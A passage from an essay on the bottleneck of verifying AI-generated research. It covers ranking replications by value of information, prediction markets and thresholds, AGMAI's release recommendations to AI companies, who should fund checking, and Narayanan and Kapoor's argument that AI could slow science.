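Suppose a government has two AI-written policy studies but only one team that can replicate them. One study finds that reminder letters help people get jobs, and the other finds that a new wage subsidy does. Suppose also that replication gives the right answer. The figures are invented.

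| | Reminder letters | Wage subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding is true | 80% | 20% |
| Gain from adopting the policy if it is true | $1 million | $20 million |
| Loss from adopting the policy if it is false | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Expected result of adopting the policy now | gain of $0.7 million | loss of $4 million |
| Best decision without a check | adopt | reject |
| Expected gain if the government checks first | $0.8 million | $4 million |
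| Value of the check | $0.1 million | $4 million |

The team should replicate the subsidy study first, although it is only a quarter as likely to be right. The government would send the letters anyway, so checking the letter study could at most prevent a small loss. Without a check, the government would reject the subsidy and give up a 20% chance of gaining $20 million. Even if replicating the subsidy study cost ten times as much as replicating the letter study, it would be worth four times as much per dollar.

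If both replications cost the same, the subsidy study should go first unless its chance of being right is below 0.5% or above 99%. The ranking therefore doesn't require an accurate probability, but it gives authors a reason to exaggerate how much their findings matter, so someone with no stake in the result should estimate the benefits.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends ranking hypotheses by similar criteria, namely how much a test would reveal, its value to society, its cost and its feasibility. It cautions that some outcomes can't be reduced to money. Yuheng Ding adds that an experiment can be worth running for what it would reveal, even if another would probably give a better result. For example, a laboratory might make a crystal from an unfamiliar chemical family because the result would help it judge hundreds of similar predictions.

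*The Verification Bottleneck*, the ICLR paper, proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide what to check first. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates. A price of 30 cents means traders put the chance at about 30%. The economist Anna Dreber and colleagues tested such markets on 41 psychology replications in 2015, and the prices predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. These markets can estimate the first row of the table but not the gains and losses. Some replications are also needed to settle the bets, so a field could check a few findings chosen at random and refund the bets on the rest.

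A statistical threshold admits only findings with strong enough evidence. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 hypotheses were true, a false-positive rate of 5% gave eight true positives and about 50 false ones. If researchers lowered the rate to 0.5% without enlarging their studies, they would get about five of each. This would shrink the queue from about 58 findings to ten, but it would also exclude about three true ones. Findings from very large datasets can pass a strict threshold even when the effect is tiny, so this rule would favour the same data-rich topics that AI already favours.

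Anomaly detection flags results that don't fit the usual pattern, such as data that seem too tidy. A major discovery may look odd too, so a flag is a better reason to check a finding early than to reject it.

The paper's provisional statuses form "verification cascades", with explicit conditions for moving a claim from one level to the next. A new use for an old drug might start as a computer prediction, move up a level after a search of health records, and again after a small trial. Doctors would learn more from these levels than from a label of "verified" or "unverified". But they might still ignore a claim's status, as Lagarde did when she cited a paper that no journal had published.

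### Who controls the queue?

Whoever decides which results get checked first influences which ones other scientists can build on. In mathematics, AI companies have much of this influence because they choose which problems to attempt and which proofs to formalize first.

In 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they instead formed an independent group of nine unpaid members at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated results and received more than 600 replies.

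In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026), AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If they continue, AGMAI asks them to release significant results as soon as possible, cite earlier work properly and formalize the proofs where they can. It also asks them to publish the prompts, time and cost for each result, and to report how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve.

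OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It published the number of problems its model had attempted and an estimate of the computing it used, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. AGMAI had also asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and promised to keep looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

AGMAI's most important recommendation for the queue is that companies should pay for work to understand their results but let existing nonprofit organisations decide who gets the money. In its October release, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation will manage the grants, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷*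 (2026). Anthropic's $5 million share includes computing and access to Claude, so not all of the $15 million is cash.

OpenAI tried another approach on October 26, when it announced three more results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. This gives specialists more control than they had over the October 6 release, though OpenAI still chose which specialists to ask.

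Other institutions have limited what people can submit. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. The following month, the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after peer review. The NIH limit gives researchers a reason to screen their own ideas, but it applies regardless of how good their applications are.

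### Who should pay for checking?

Whoever produces a finding decides how clearly to present it, but other people usually do most of the checking. Assuming, as before, three days per audit and $100 an hour, auditing the formal statements for October's 372 problems would cost about $890,000. The computing for the results cost very roughly $37,000 to $372,000, not counting failed attempts. If OpenAI had to pay for the audits, it would have a reason to make them quicker by using Mathlib's definitions.

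Everyone who uses a theorem benefits from knowing that it is true, so charging only its producer seems unfair. A fee that a large company would hardly notice could also stop a graduate student from submitting a good result.

Medicine shows another problem with making producers pay. Regulators judge the results of drug trials, but companies' funding largely determines which drugs are tested, and new uses for off-patent drugs mostly go untested.

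The fairest arrangement is probably for companies that release findings in bulk to pay into a fund that someone else controls, as AGMAI recommends. Governments could then pay for checks that would benefit many people but that no company would buy. According to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), the declaration also mentions public investment in infrastructure. So far, more of the American money described earlier has gone to laboratories than to replication, with $100 million for automated laboratories and $6.76 million for the Center for Open Science's part of SCORE.

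Money can't remove every backlog quickly. $15 million would pay for 6,250 statement audits at $2,400 each, but the estimated 200 mathematicians qualified to do them would need 19 years. Training more auditors and building better tools would probably help more than paying existing auditors.

### Could AI slow science?

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may increase the number of papers while slowing progress. They note that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, for example, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades to be about as important as earlier ones.

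Narayanan and Kapoor think the growing number of papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many, so they concentrate on well-known work, and authors with unfamiliar ideas struggle to get noticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often. If they are right, using AI to produce more papers would not remove the delay, because scientists still could not read more of them.

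They also worry that AI could solve problems without helping anyone understand the answers. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but others found his write-ups hard to follow. Graduate students stopped working on foliations because they thought Thurston was finishing the subject, even though interesting questions remained. AI could have this effect on many subjects at once.

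A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it disputes were predicting what much more capable systems would do. This is the strongest reply, and recent mathematics supports it. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and produced results on hundreds of other open problems. Some of these results are major advances. Computers can also now check many proofs, which removes part of the wait for verification.

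Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about understanding still applies. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said on a podcast that he couldn't get through even the opening pages of the Navier–Stokes proof.

Their argument is also stronger where checks remain slow. The economist Catalini points out in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that until someone verifies a rare success, it is worth only the average value of the untested candidates it is mixed in with. If one untested compound in 1,000 is worth $10 million and the others are worth nothing, each is worth $10,000 on average, and a laboratory that spends $20,000 on each test will lose money. If AI raised the share of valuable compounds to one in 100, each would be worth $100,000 on average, and the laboratory would find ten times as many valuable compounds with the same number of tests.
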